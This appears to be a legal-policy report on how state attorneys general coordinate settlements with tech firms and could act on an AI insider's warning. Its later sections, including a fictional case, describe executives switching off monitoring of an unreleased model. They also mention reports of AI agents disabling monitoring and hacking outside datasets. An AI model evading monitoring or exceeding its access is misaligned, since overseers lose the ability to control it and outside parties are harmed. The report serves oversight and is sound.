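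Uber learned in November 2016 that hackers had taken the names and contact details of 57 million passengers and drivers. Top executives directed the company to pay the hackers $100,000 to keep quiet, according to *AG Healey Leads Multistate Coalition in Reaching $148 Million Settlement With Uber* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2018). Uber did not publicly admit the breach until a year later, Fox Business reported in *Uber to pay $148M settlement to 50 states for 2016 data breach*.

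Equifax, a credit reporting company, announced in September 2017 that hackers had stolen data on about 148 million people. It had known about a critical software flaw but had not fully fixed it, and it failed to notice the hackers for 76 days, according to the D.C. Attorney General's Office in *50 Attorneys General Secure $600 Million From Equifax*.

The fifth case concerned Google's tracking of people's locations (Tennessee Attorney General's Office, *40 Attorneys General Announce Historic Google Settlement over Location Tracking*, 2022).

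The table counts Washington, D.C. and Puerto Rico as members where they took part:

| Settlement | Trigger | Members | Time from trigger | Paid to the states | Average per member | Main promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Street View, March 2013 | Discovery of the data collection in 2010 | 39 | About 3 years | $7 million | $180,000 | Destroy the data, train staff, teach the public about wireless security |
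| Google and Safari, November 2013 | Press reports in February 2012 | 38 | 1 year 9 months | $17 million | $447,000 | Stop overriding cookie settings, explain cookies better |
| Uber, September 2018 | Uber's admission in November 2017 | 51 | 10 months | $148 million | $2.9 million | Run a security program, accept outside assessments, let staff raise ethics concerns |
| Equifax, July 2019 | Equifax's announcement in September 2017 | 50 | 1 year 10 months | $175 million, plus up to $425 million for consumers | $3.5 million | Collect less data, fix flaws faster, monitor networks |
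| Google location tracking, November 2022 | Associated Press story in August 2018 | 40 | 4 years 3 months | $391.5 million | $9.8 million | Make settings clearer, limit some uses of location data |

Coalition size explains little of the difference in settlement amounts. Google faced 39 coalition members over Street View and 40 over location tracking, but its 2022 location settlement was 56 times as large. Uber faced the largest of the five coalitions but paid well under half that amount. Google's location tracking had lasted for years and supported its advertising business, and several states had already sued over it.

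Individual states' shares also differed widely from the averages. California received $26 million of the Uber settlement, according to PYMNTS's *Uber Agrees To Pay $145M Fine To Settle Data Breach Lawsuit*, while Massachusetts received $7.1 million. States that do more of the work can receive more. Connecticut led the Street View investigation and received $520,823, nearly three times the average. Arizona received a larger share because it had served on the executive committee, according to the Arizona Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Tom Horne Joins $7 Million Multi-State Settlement* (2013).

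Even the larger payments were small for the companies. The Associated Press estimated in *Google to pay $17M to settle Safari privacy case* (2013) that Google could earn the Safari payment in just over three hours. The $391.5 million payment equaled a little less than a day of Google's advertising revenue in 2020.

In 2013 Google promised the states that it would train employees in privacy and would not mislead people about how to control the advertising in their browsers. The AGs later concluded that it had misled people about location tracking since at least 2014. The 2013 promises were narrow enough that Google could do this without clearly breaking them. A settlement with an AI developer would have the same weakness if it covered only the kind of test that had gone wrong.

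None of the five announcements credits a confidential report from an employee. Uber's case comes closest to what an AI insider might reveal, because executives hid a serious incident from the authorities. It was also the quickest. By the time the states investigated, Uber had admitted the main facts, and state laws required prompt notice of a breach, so little was left to dispute. Uber had to create a program for employees to report ethics concerns about their colleagues, but those reports go to the company, not to an AG.

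### Google's separate settlements over location tracking

In August 2018 the Associated Press revealed that Google "records your movements even when you explicitly tell it not to". Google collected location data through two account settings: Location History, which was off by default, and Web & App Activity, which was on by default. A user who had switched off Location History could therefore still be tracked through Web & App Activity.

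Arizona opened its own investigation and sued Google in May 2020, according to its attorney general's office in *Attorney General Mark Brnovich Achieves Historic $85 Million Settlement with Google*. Washington State investigated with the other states but sued alone in January 2022, according to its attorney general's office in *AG more than doubles Washington recovery by rejecting multistate settlement*. Indiana sued after talks between Google and the coalition stalled, according to its attorney general's office in *Attorney General Todd Rokita secures $20 million settlement with Google* (2022). Texas also sued in 2022.

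Google settled with Arizona in October 2022 and with the 40 states a month later. The others followed over the next three years. The amounts per resident below use rounded population estimates:

| Who settled | Amount | Amount per resident | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 states together | $391.5 million | About $1.70 | Location |
| Arizona | $85 million | About $12 | Location |
| Indiana | $20 million | About $3 | Location |
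| Washington, D.C. | $9.5 million | About $14 | Location |
| Washington State | $39.9 million | About $5 | Location |
| California | $93 million | About $2.40 | Location |
| Texas | $1.375 billion | About $44 | Location, private browsing, and face and voice data |

Apart from Texas's, these claims match closely. The complaints concern the same two settings, and each state relied on its own law against deceptive or unfair practices. California used its false advertising law and the UCL, according to the law firm Hunton (2023). Without a coalition, California won a settlement worth 93 times the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53.

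Every government that settled alone received more per resident than the 40 states did on average. Arizona called its settlement the largest per capita that Google had paid in a case of this kind. D.C. later received more per resident with its $9.5 million settlement, which the D.C. Attorney General's Office announced in *AG Racine Announces Google Must Pay $9.5 Million*.

Washington and Indiana both claim to have at least roughly doubled what they would have received in the coalition. The claims are plausible, though both offices had an interest in making them. Minnesota's share of the coalition's money was about $8.25 million, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Ellison reaches historic settlement with Google over location-tracking practices* (2022). That is roughly $1.45 per resident. At that rate, Indiana would have received about $10 million and Washington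 about $11 million.

Washington obtained few additional reforms along with the extra money. Google promised the state that it would give users more information when they turn on a location setting, make disclosures they could not miss, and provide a detailed web page about location data. The 40 states had already obtained almost the same promises, along with limits on how Google used and stored some of the data.

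The comparison also doesn't prove that the other states should have sued alone. Paying the 40 states at Arizona's rate would have cost Google about $2.7 billion, and it might have gone to trial instead. Once it had settled with those states, it could afford to pay a few others more generously. The coalition also contributed to the separate settlements, at least in Washington, whose lawyers had taken part in the joint investigation.

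The coalition probably benefited from the lawsuits in turn. By November 2022 Google had paid Arizona and failed to get Washington's case dismissed, so it had good reason to settle with the 40 states before more of them sued.

Acting outside the main group did not help every state. Maine received over $4 million as a member of the 40-member coalition, according to *40 Attorneys General Announce Historic Google Settlement Over Location Tracking Practices* (Maine Attorney General's Office, 2022). New Hampshire, which has about as many people, was not in that coalition. It later joined a group of five attorneys general and expected $1.8 million of the group's $9 million settlement, according to *Attorney General Formella Announces Multistate Settlement with Google* (New Hampshire Attorney General's Office).

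New Hampshire's group won a requirement that Google automatically delete location data collected through Web & App Activity after 30 days. This requirement is missing from Tennessee's summary of the larger deal. It could protect people more than another explanatory page would, because they do not have to find or understand a setting.

### What Texas's privacy settlements covered

Texas won $1.375 billion on its own, and its Attorney General's Office pointed out that 40 states together had won almost a billion dollars less. Only part of the Texas settlement concerned the same conduct, so the difference is weaker evidence for acting alone than it appears.

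Texas sued Google twice in 2022. In the first lawsuit, it accused Google of deceiving people about location tracking and about Chrome's "Incognito" mode, which many users believed was private. According to the law firm Bracewell (2025), Texas used Google's privacy policy as evidence. In the second, Texas alleged that Google Photos, Google Assistant and a Nest home device had collected face and voice data without consent.

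The second suit relied on a Texas law on biometric identifiers, which are physical features, such as faces and voices, that can identify a person. MediaPost's *Google To Pay $1.375 Billion To Resolve Texas Privacy Battle* notes that only the AG can enforce the law and that each violation can cost up to $25,000. At that maximum, penalties for 55,000 violations would equal the whole settlement, in a state of about 31 million people. At California's UCL rate of $2,500, it would take 550,000 violations to reach the same amount.

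The announcements do not break down the settlement by claim, but the biometric claims were probably worth much more than the location claims. In January 2025 a Texas appeals court had dismissed the location and browsing case, finding that Texas courts lacked authority over Google because none of its roughly 5,500 employees in the state had made the privacy statements at issue. Texas's appeal was still pending when it settled. OpenAI could make a similar argument in states where it has few employees and did not write its safety claims.

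A different court had also ruled for Google on a narrower point, letting it question the state about its allegations in both cases, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google to Pay Texas $1.4 Billion to End Privacy Cases* (2025). Google settled despite these rulings, presumably because losing the biometric case could have cost it far more. It did not admit wrongdoing and said the claims were old and concerned policies it had since changed.

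Texas's earlier case against Meta supports this explanation. In July 2024 Meta agreed to pay $1.4 billion over five years for running facial recognition on photographs uploaded to Facebook. It was the first lawsuit under the biometric law, and the state settled it in about two years. The case involved no location claim and no coalition, yet the payment was almost the same as Google's.

Texas's results therefore owe more to its biometric law than to its acting alone. The law set a high penalty for something companies had done to millions of people. An AG investigating a dangerous model test would have no comparable law to use unless a legislature passed one.

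Texas also hired outside lawyers on terms that few offices could match from their own budgets. Norton Rose Fulbright could receive up to 27% of the net recovery in the location case and up to 18% in the biometric case, Bloomberg Government reported. The two firms in the Meta case billed $136 million combined. A small state could also offer a percentage, but its cases would be worth less, so it would have more trouble attracting a firm.

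### Cambridge Analytica and the 2018 letter to Facebook

In March 2018 Christopher Wylie, a former employee of the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, told journalists how the firm had used data from tens of millions of Facebook users. A professor had gathered the data through an app and sold it to the firm, as MediaPost recounts in *Court Restores D.C. Charges Against Meta*.

Within days, New York and Massachusetts opened a joint investigation, New Jersey began its own, and the AGs of 37 states and territories sent questions to Mark Zuckerberg, according to Route Fifty's *State AGs Have Questions for Facebook’s Zuckerberg* (2018). They sent the letter nine days after Wylie's account appeared, slightly faster than the response to Meta's leaked chatbot rules in 2025, but the results took far longer to arrive.

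In Massachusetts, the AG was still trying to get records from Facebook three years after the letter. Facebook had begun an internal investigation after the scandal to find apps that might have misused data, and the AG wanted to know which apps it had identified. In January 2020 a judge ordered the company to hand over information about thousands of them, Claims Journal (2020) reported. Facebook appealed. In 2021 the state's highest court ruled that the AG might have a right to information from the internal investigation, but told a lower court to decide which documents, according to CommonWealth Beacon.

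D.C. sued Facebook in 2018 over Cambridge Analytica's data mining. It lost in June 2023, when a judge ruled that Facebook had disclosed its policies so clearly and repeatedly that they could not have misled consumers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Facebook Beats D.C. Suit Over Cambridge Analytica’s Data Mining* (2023). An appeals court revived the case in July 2025 because the judge had demanded stronger proof than the law required, according to Bloomberg Law's *DC Gets Facebook User Data Deception Lawsuit Revived on Appeal* (2025).

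By then, Meta was trying to settle the remaining US cases, according to Hughes (2025) in *Cambridge Analytica case revived in DC*. In May 2026 another D.C. judge refused to dismiss the district's claims against Zuckerberg personally, finding that D.C. had alleged enough facts to suggest he had contributed to misleading statements about privacy (MLex's *DC judge denies Zuckerberg's bid to dismiss DC Cambridge Analytica suit* quotes the ruling).

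The states received money in August 2026, more than eight years after the letter, as part of Meta's settlement over young users. Tech Policy Press put the Cambridge Analytica portion at $459 million. GBH (2026) reported that in Massachusetts, that portion resolves claims that Facebook failed to protect people's information and continued to mislead them.

If the figure is right, the states won more over Cambridge Analytica than 40 of them had won from Google over location tracking. But Meta was also trying to end a trial about children's safety in which the states were seeking far larger penalties. The privacy claims might have been worth much less on their own, and D.C. had already lost once on similar claims.

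Large groups of AGs responded quickly to the misuse of personal data at both Uber and Facebook. Uber had broken a clear duty to report a breach, and it settled in ten months. Facebook, however, could argue that it had told users how apps might obtain their data. An AI company employee who can show that the company broke a specific rule will probably help a coalition more than one who reveals alarming conduct that the company partly disclosed.

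Wylie had worked for Cambridge Analytica, so he could explain what it did with the data but not what Facebook's managers knew. The states needed Facebook's own records for that. An outside contractor who tests a developer's models would have a similar problem in a dispute about what the developer's executives had decided.

### What researchers have found

Academic studies support the idea that AGs acting together can change national policy, but they do not measure how much each additional state adds.

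Political scientist Paul Nolette's *Federalism on Trial* (2015) examines decades of coordinated state litigation, with detailed studies of drug company and environmental cases. Nolette argues that AGs have become national policymakers, using lawsuits and settlements to change how whole industries operate without a new act of Congress. The 2022 Google settlement fits this account, since 40 states used general consumer laws to set rules for a practice that no federal privacy law clearly addressed.

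For *The Privacy Policymaking of State Attorneys General* (2016), law professor Danielle Citron interviewed AGs and their staff and obtained documents from their offices through public records requests. She found that AGs had filled gaps in federal privacy law and helped set standards that companies came to follow. Coordination let offices share expertise that many could not have developed alone. The study gives strong evidence of how the offices work, but officials may overestimate how much they changed companies.

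Elysa Dishman, also a law professor, is more wary. Dishman's *Class Action Squared* (2020) compares a multistate action to a class action, in which a few lawyers represent a large group of people who do little themselves. Lead states similarly represent passive member states, and each AG represents the state's public. At both levels, the negotiators may want something different from the people they represent. For example, a lead AG might prefer a quick announcement to a stronger settlement, and the passive members may not know enough about the evidence to object. This argument is about incentives and does not establish how often coalitions settle for too little.

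*Strategies of Public UDAP Enforcement* (2018), by Prentiss Cox, Amy Widman and Mark Totten, has the broadest data. It compares how state and federal offices handled consumer protection cases resolved in 2014. The offices differed widely in how much they enforced the law and in the kinds of cases they chose, so the members of a coalition bring very different experience to it. But resolved cases cannot show what a state that joined a coalition would have won alone.

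### Why strong cases attract more states

Many states took part in the largest settlements, but that doesn't show that the number of states produced the money, because large coalitions may form around cases that would have gone well anyway. AGs usually decide whether to join after they know something about the case. If the evidence is good and the public is angry, joining takes little work and the state can expect a share of the settlement. If the evidence is weak, an AG has better uses for the staff.

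All 50 states and D.C. joined the case against Uber, but the company had already admitted hiding the data breach. Ten states might have won much the same amount per resident, and the fifty-first member probably made little difference. Equifax faced pressure from federal agencies and private class actions at the same time, so the coalition was not the only reason for what the company paid.

The same problem affects cases that states brought alone. Arizona and Washington chose to sue Google, and offices that choose to sue tend to have more lawyers, better laws or more determined leaders. A state without those advantages might not have done as well. Politics can matter too. Ken Paxton, the Texas AG who won the largest privacy settlements, cited them in a campaign for the US Senate, Bloomberg Government reported.

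A better test would compare similar violations where the number of states differed for some unrelated reason. The Google location case comes closest, because the company and most of the claims were the same. It suggests that being in a large group did not raise the payment per resident, but it cannot show what the 40 states would have received without a coalition, and many of them would probably not have brought a case.

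### Weaker terms or wider reach

Critics argue that coalitions settle for terms acceptable to their least demanding members. Massachusetts's experience with Equifax seems to support this. The state refused to join the 2019 settlement and received $18.2 million nine months later. Maura Healey, then its attorney general, said that staying out had brought more money and stricter conditions, according to WBUR's *Equifax To Pay Mass. $18.2 Million In Settlement, AG Healey Announces* (2020).

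Indiana also stayed out of the coalition and received $19.5 million, more than any of the 48 member states received from their shared $175 million, according to the Indiana Attorney General's Office in *AG Curtis Hill secures $19.5 million Equifax settlement for Hoosier consumers* (2020). Apart from distribution costs, all of Indiana's money was for consumers, while most of Massachusetts's went to the state's general fund.

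Dividing the payments by the number of people whose data the hackers took gives a more complicated picture:

| Who settled | Paid to the government | People affected | Amount per person affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition as a whole | $175 million | About 141 million | About $1.25 |
| Washington, D.C. (in the coalition) | At least $4 million | About 350,000 | At least $11 |
| Massachusetts | $18.2 million | 3 million | About $6 |
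| Indiana | $19.5 million | 3.9 million | About $5 |

The coalition's figure leaves out the consumer fund of up to $425 million. Equifax set up that fund in connection with federal settlements and private class actions, so people in Massachusetts and Indiana could probably claim from it too.

The two states that stayed out of the coalition did much better than its average, but D.C. did even better as a member. It was one of the 11 leaders of the investigation, and small members may also have received a minimum payment. A state with few residents can therefore gain more from a coalition than its population would suggest, which also helps explain why Maine did better than New Hampshire against Google.

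It is less clear that Massachusetts won stricter conditions than the coalition did. The state's settlement required Equifax to collect less data, keep its software up to date, monitor its security and accept outside reviews, but the coalition had already obtained most of these terms in some form. As in Washington's case against Google, a state acting alone seems to have gained more in money than in changes to the company's behavior.

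The criticism also overstates the power of the least demanding member, because a company that wants to end a case everywhere has to satisfy the more ambitious states as well. If it offers too little, they can leave, as Indiana and Washington did. The bigger danger is a coalition that no state is prepared to leave. The company will know that a small office that cannot afford a trial has little choice but to accept what the lead states negotiate.

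The threat of a lawsuit from even a few coalition members can therefore raise the settlement offer to all of them. Arizona spent more than two years in court against Google, which an office with two consumer protection lawyers could hardly have done. But Maine received over $4 million, and its residents received clearer information about location tracking, without the state having to sue.

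## Acting on a warning that company leaders are misusing AI models

Google, Uber and Equifax all mishandled personal data, so nearly every state had residents with a complaint. An employee of an AI company may instead warn that a few executives are secretly using a powerful model to gain power or escape oversight. Such misuse may be the most serious thing an insider could report, but consumer protection statutes are poorly suited to it because it may not have harmed any customers. In OpenAI's case, the best legal tools belong to two states that supervise the company's nonprofit parent as a charity.

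### Three kinds of warning

An employee may report that a product harms its users, that the company has misled the public about safety, or that its leaders are secretly misusing a model inside the company. Attorneys general need different legal grounds to act on each kind of report.

| Warning | Example | Best legal grounds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to users | A chatbot encourages a teenager's suicide | Deception, unfairness, defective design | Disputes about what caused the harm |
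| False public safety claims | A company says staff review every risky test, but they do not | Deception, SB 53's ban on false statements | Few customers may have read the claim |
| Secret internal misuse | Executives use an unreleased model to get around their own board | Breach of a published framework, charity law, computer-crime law | Perhaps no deceived customer and no victim yet |

AGs already know how to bring cases about harm to users, as Florida and the eight states that sued in October have done. They are also used to cases about false safety claims, provided that someone can compare the claim with the company's conduct. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking its safety commitments, the model was already public. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman had also said it was the first to reach "high" cybersecurity risk under the company's framework. Outsiders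 can't compare claims with conduct when executives use a model in secret.

Late in the drafting of SB 53, legislators removed risk assessments of internally used models from the public disclosure requirements and had companies send confidential summaries to the state instead, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. A company that has said nothing publicly about internal use has made no public statement that its executives could contradict. But a large developer's published framework must still cover catastrophic risk from internal use, and an AG should read that part first. If the company promised there to monitor or review internal use, secret use could make that promise deceptive, and breaking the framework would also violate SB 53.

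The act's definition of catastrophic risk is another obstacle. It covers a model that evades the control of its developer or user, but a model that carries out a chief executive's scheme is not evading control. It covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and the executive may be overseeing the attack closely. An employee who reports such a plan should therefore identify a broken rule, such as a commitment in the framework, rather than rely on the danger alone for protection from retaliation.

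Under a test that many states borrow from federal law, a practice is unfair, even without a false statement, if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. A plan to outmaneuver a company's board would rarely meet that test. Public nuisance, which California has alleged over OpenAI's testing, requires a threat to the community. Such a plan would not pose one, though a model that could attack outside networks might.

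Whether computer-crime law applies depends on whose systems the executives use. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that people do not break the main federal hacking law merely by misusing information they are entitled to access. Executives who run their own company's model on its servers are probably not hacking. If they direct the model to break into a regulator's email, they probably are. A prosecutor could then seek a search warrant, which gives the company no warning and little time to delete anything.

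The outside victim of the Hugging Face attack found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua. When misuse happens secretly inside a company, there may be nobody outside to report it.

### Charity law and the two states that supervise OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit headquartered in California, and the nonprofit still controls the business. Under Delaware law, the AG represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's AG supervises charities that operate or hold assets in the state, including those formed elsewhere. In a charity case, either office has to show that the people responsible for the charity are failing its mission or misusing its assets, but it doesn't have to find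 a customer who believed an advertisement.

The two AGs, Rob Bonta of California and Kathy Jennings of Delaware, used this authority when OpenAI wanted to restructure. On September 5, 2025, after meeting with the company, they wrote to its board about reports of suicides linked to chatbots. They told the board that safe deployment was "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission" and that their offices would enforce it (AP News). They also wrote that the restructuring plan "is subject to review" (Singer, Stempson and colleagues, 2025, *Too Much Chatter?*).

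Most of the AGs who had written to AI companies in August could only threaten to use their consumer and criminal laws later, but Bonta and Jennings could object to a transaction that OpenAI badly wanted to complete. Bonta acknowledged to Bloomberg that OpenAI had an incentive beyond user safety to make changes.

OpenAI had planned to remove the nonprofit from control of the business. After the Delaware and California attorneys general intervened, it agreed to turn the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, under the nonprofit's control. Delaware spent more than a year on its review and hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser. California investigated for a year and a half, according to *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025). In October 2025, both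 offices declined to object to the plan in return for commitments from OpenAI.

### What OpenAI promised

California's terms are in the California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which both sides signed. The main ones for an insider's warning are:

- The nonprofit appoints the for-profit company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.
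- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee oversees how the company develops and deploys models, and can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds.
- Senior company officials must be available to meet the AG's office every quarter, and more often as needed.
- OpenAI must give 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, a change of mission or a move out of California.
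- The San Francisco Superior Court will settle disputes, and OpenAI accepts its authority.

The quarterly meetings could be unusually useful because Bonta's staff could ask, as a routine question, how executives use unreleased models, without revealing that anyone had complained. The agreement on courts also spares California the kind of fight over jurisdiction that Texas had with Google.

The commitments would only partly address secret misuse. The power to halt a release does not help much with a model that nobody intends to release. The committee can also require other "mitigation measures" and oversees development, so it could probably order executives to stop, but only if it knew about the misuse. The memorandum sets no penalty for a breach. It also places duties mainly on the organizations and their boards, so an AG might have to sue the nonprofit for failing to control an executive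 instead of suing the executive.

The two boards can also overlap heavily. California required only that the committee's chair and one other director serve on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. The critic Weissman, quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. That was a fair criticism of OpenAI's record, but a legal power the board has never used can still matter if an AG asks a court to make the board use it. Jennings said her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom", as quoted by Not For Private Gain, a campaign that scrutinized the restructuring.

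### Calls to reopen the deal

Bonta agreed not to object on the condition that OpenAI had left out no facts material to his review. An insider who can prove that OpenAI left out such facts would give him grounds to argue that the condition was not met. Evidence of misuse that began in 2026 could show that the company was breaking its continuing promises, but it would not show that OpenAI left out facts in 2025, because the misuse had not yet happened.

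In May 2026 a coalition of more than 50 labor, philanthropic and civic groups urged Bonta to revisit the deal. According to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), the groups relied on evidence from the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. They argued that OpenAI's leaders had judged its structure by what they personally stood to gain, and that text messages between Altman and Microsoft executives cast doubt on the board's independence. They wanted an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets and a review of whether its governance prevented conflicts of interest.

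These requests concern money and independence more than dangerous models. A compromised board is still a serious problem for an insider, because the board is supposed to stop executives who misuse a model. But reopening the deal would be hard, since investors and employees have relied on the new structure.

Bonta has not taken that route in court. California's November suit names the nonprofit as a defendant, but its caption does not cite charity law. The 2025 memorandum did not prevent the suit, because each side kept its rights in other litigation. Baker (2026) reported in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that Delaware served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena a year after approving the restructuring.

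These two states may therefore matter more than forty others when a warning is about OpenAI's leaders. Their AGs have regular access to the company and a duty to protect its mission, and they don't need to prove a sale. They lack these advantages with most other developers. Google and Meta are ordinary companies, and Anthropic is a public benefit corporation that no charity controls. Shareholders, not AGs, normally enforce a public benefit corporation's mission.

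### An invented case and its first week

Suppose Larkfield, a fictional AI company in San Francisco, has a nonprofit parent in Delaware and an agreement with California like OpenAI's. Its published framework promises that staff will monitor every use of an unreleased model and that a safety committee will approve each use in advance.

One Monday, a safety evaluator discovers that three executives have been using an unreleased model for six weeks without approval and with monitoring switched off. The executives have had it search directors' messages on the company's servers and plan how to replace directors who might oppose them. They intend to connect it to the internet the following Monday.

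The evaluator has three documents from ordinary work: a log of 43 sessions, an executive's written instruction to switch off monitoring, and the work order for the internet connection. A fast and competent AG's office might proceed like this:

| Day | Step | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | The evaluator consults a lawyer and reports to California's AG | Copying more files than necessary invites a trade secret claim |
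| Tuesday | The office compares the documents with the framework and finds an outside expert to read the log | The expert may have ties to Larkfield |
| Wednesday | The AG tells Delaware's AG and considers approaching the safety committee's chair | Every additional person could alert the executives |
| Thursday | The AG files a lawsuit and notifies Larkfield of a hearing | The executives could delete records overnight |
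| Friday | A judge hears the request for an emergency order | The judge may want more proof |

The AG should tell very few people that week. Delaware can use its own authority over the nonprofit. If the executives had broken into someone else's computers, federal prosecutors would need to know. Other states could do little by Friday, and a draft letter circulating among dozens of offices could reach Larkfield before the court papers did.

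A letter ordering Larkfield to preserve evidence has the same problem. The 15 AGs who wrote to OpenAI in August 2026 lost nothing by announcing their letter, because everyone already knew about the attack. But if Larkfield received a letter on Tuesday, three executives would learn that someone had talked. The AG would do better to deliver it with the lawsuit on Thursday.

This timetable is much faster than the states' response to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI disclosed the attack on July 21, according to Boone, and California sued 118 days later.

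### When a judge can act within days

A temporary restraining order is a short-term emergency order that keeps a situation from getting worse until a fuller hearing. In California, the party requesting one normally has to notify the other side by 10 a.m. on the previous court day. A judge can waive notice if great or irreparable harm would occur before the other side could be heard and there is good reason not to warn them, such as evidence that the executives would destroy the logs. If the judge issues an order without notice, the fuller hearing takes place within 15 days, or 22 for good cause. The judge then decides whether to issue a preliminary injunction, which can last until trial.

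Before granting a preliminary injunction, a judge considers how likely the state is to win and who would suffer more from a wrong decision. The California Supreme Court held in *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983) that if a government is enforcing a law that specifically allows injunctions and shows that it will probably win, the judge presumes that the public would suffer more than the defendant. The defendant can rebut this by showing that the order would cause it grave or irreparable harm.

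The UCL allows injunctions, including against someone who only "proposes" to break it. Bonta would need to show four things:

- Larkfield publicly promised monitoring and approval.
- The executives used the model without either.
- The promise was likely to mislead the public, such as business customers who relied on it.
- The misuse will probably continue without an order.

The framework proves the promise, the log and the written instruction show the breach, and the work order shows what will happen on Monday. The weakest point is whether anyone relied on the promise. Larkfield could argue that nobody chose its products because of how executives use unreleased models. The AG could avoid this question by basing the UCL claim on the breach of SB 53, if the court allowed it. A charity claim would also help, because it depends on the directors' duties rather than customers' beliefs.

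These documents would give the AG a fair chance of winning a narrow order. It could require Larkfield to keep the model off the internet, restore monitoring and preserve every log, and an outside expert could check all three. A judge is unlikely to forbid executives to "seek power", because nobody could tell when they had disobeyed. The narrow order would be only a small burden on an honest company, which makes it easier to grant.

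Larger orders take longer. California and three of its cities sued Uber and Lyft in May 2020 for treating drivers as contractors. They won a preliminary injunction in August, but it did not take effect while the companies appealed, and in November voters approved an exemption for the companies.

### The same report without documents

Suppose the evaluator saw the sessions on a colleague's screen and heard an executive describe the plan, but has no copies of anything. The AG can still submit the evaluator's sworn statement. Larkfield would have to see it to respond, so the evaluator could hardly remain anonymous. The executive's own words would carry some weight, but a colleague's secondhand account would carry much less.

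Larkfield could then file sworn statements from all three executives that they were running an authorized security test, and it could also blame the software. Boone reported that OpenAI's agents have been able to disable monitoring, and that the company later published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. An agent rather than an executive might therefore be responsible for a missing log at Larkfield. The written instruction in the documented version would settle who was responsible, but the evaluator's memory might not.

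There may be few witnesses other than the insider. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the evaluation group METR has told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on instructions in the prompt. If an executive switches off an automated monitor, possibly no human was watching the model.

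A judge would probably refuse to restrict the model on this evidence alone, but an order to preserve the logs is more likely. The AG could ask for a meeting under the agreement, subpoena the log and question the colleague under oath. Even if Larkfield cooperated, this could take weeks, and the executives would have connected the model by then.

With the documents, a judge could thus hear the case in a week rather than after months of investigation. That is not a reason for an employee to take everything within reach. A precise description of the log and the server that holds it would let the AG ask the judge on the first day to protect those records.

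### For and against involving more states

The best reason to involve other states is that one AG may be too close to the company. The 2025 memorandum notes that OpenAI brings thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year in economic benefits to California. Bonta's statement on the restructuring listed OpenAI's commitment to stay in the state among the concessions he won. A company that can threaten to leave has some power over the official who supervises it, and Iowa's AG has much less to lose from such a threat.

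An honest AG can also misjudge the people involved. In September 2025 Bonta told Bloomberg that Altman had seemed "authentically committed" to addressing concerns about children's safety. Altman may well have been sincere, but an employee who had reported him to Bonta that month would have had reason to want a second AG's office involved, so that another state could continue if California dropped the case.

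However, a coalition is slow and can leak, and its members might struggle to explain why the matter concerns their states. If executives in San Francisco have misused a model without harming anyone in Vermont, a Vermont judge may doubt that the state's consumer law applies. Few attorney general offices could interpret the model's usage log. Political support would also be harder to find. Far fewer attorneys general signed the letter about the Hugging Face attack than the one about sexualized chats with children, and a letter about a plot against a board of directors might attract even fewer.

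Many AGs want stronger tools. The 26 who wrote to Congress in September 2026 asked it to establish a comprehensive regulatory framework for AI immediately (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI*, 2026). The group, led by New York's AG, warned that AI could soon threaten the financial system, critical infrastructure and national security (Connecticut Daily Intel, *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI*, 2026).

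In the Larkfield case, it makes sense to start with two states and add others once the lawsuit is public, because secrecy matters less by then. The other AGs could look for customers who had relied on the false promise, and would be ready to act if California settled for too little.

### Whether a board or a federal agency could act faster

A company's board could act fastest because directors don't need to persuade a judge before they suspend an executive, cut off access to a model or bring in outside investigators. They could do all three in an afternoon. SB 53 also makes it safer to alert them. Large developers must share reports from their anonymous internal channel with officers and directors at least quarterly, except any officer or director accused in them. But an evaluator with only a week to act could not wait for the next quarterly summary and would need to reach the committee's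 chair directly.

Executives who want to escape oversight will probably start with the board. At Larkfield, executives were already reading directors' messages. Directors may also depend on the people they are meant to supervise. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but employees threatened to leave and he returned within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats.

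Federal agencies can act nationwide. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can ask a federal court for an emergency order against deceptive or unfair practices, and the FBI can search a company's offices if a judge finds probable cause of a crime. The evaluator could contact either agency on the same Monday and keep SB 53's protection.

The FTC, like the states, would still have to fit the case into consumer law, and federal prosecutors would need evidence of a crime. Both also answer to the president's administration, so an employee might reasonably trust a state more if the executives were using the model to help federal officials or had close ties to them. If the model were about to attack a power grid, the employee should call the FBI before any attorney general, because agents with a warrant could seize the servers that night.
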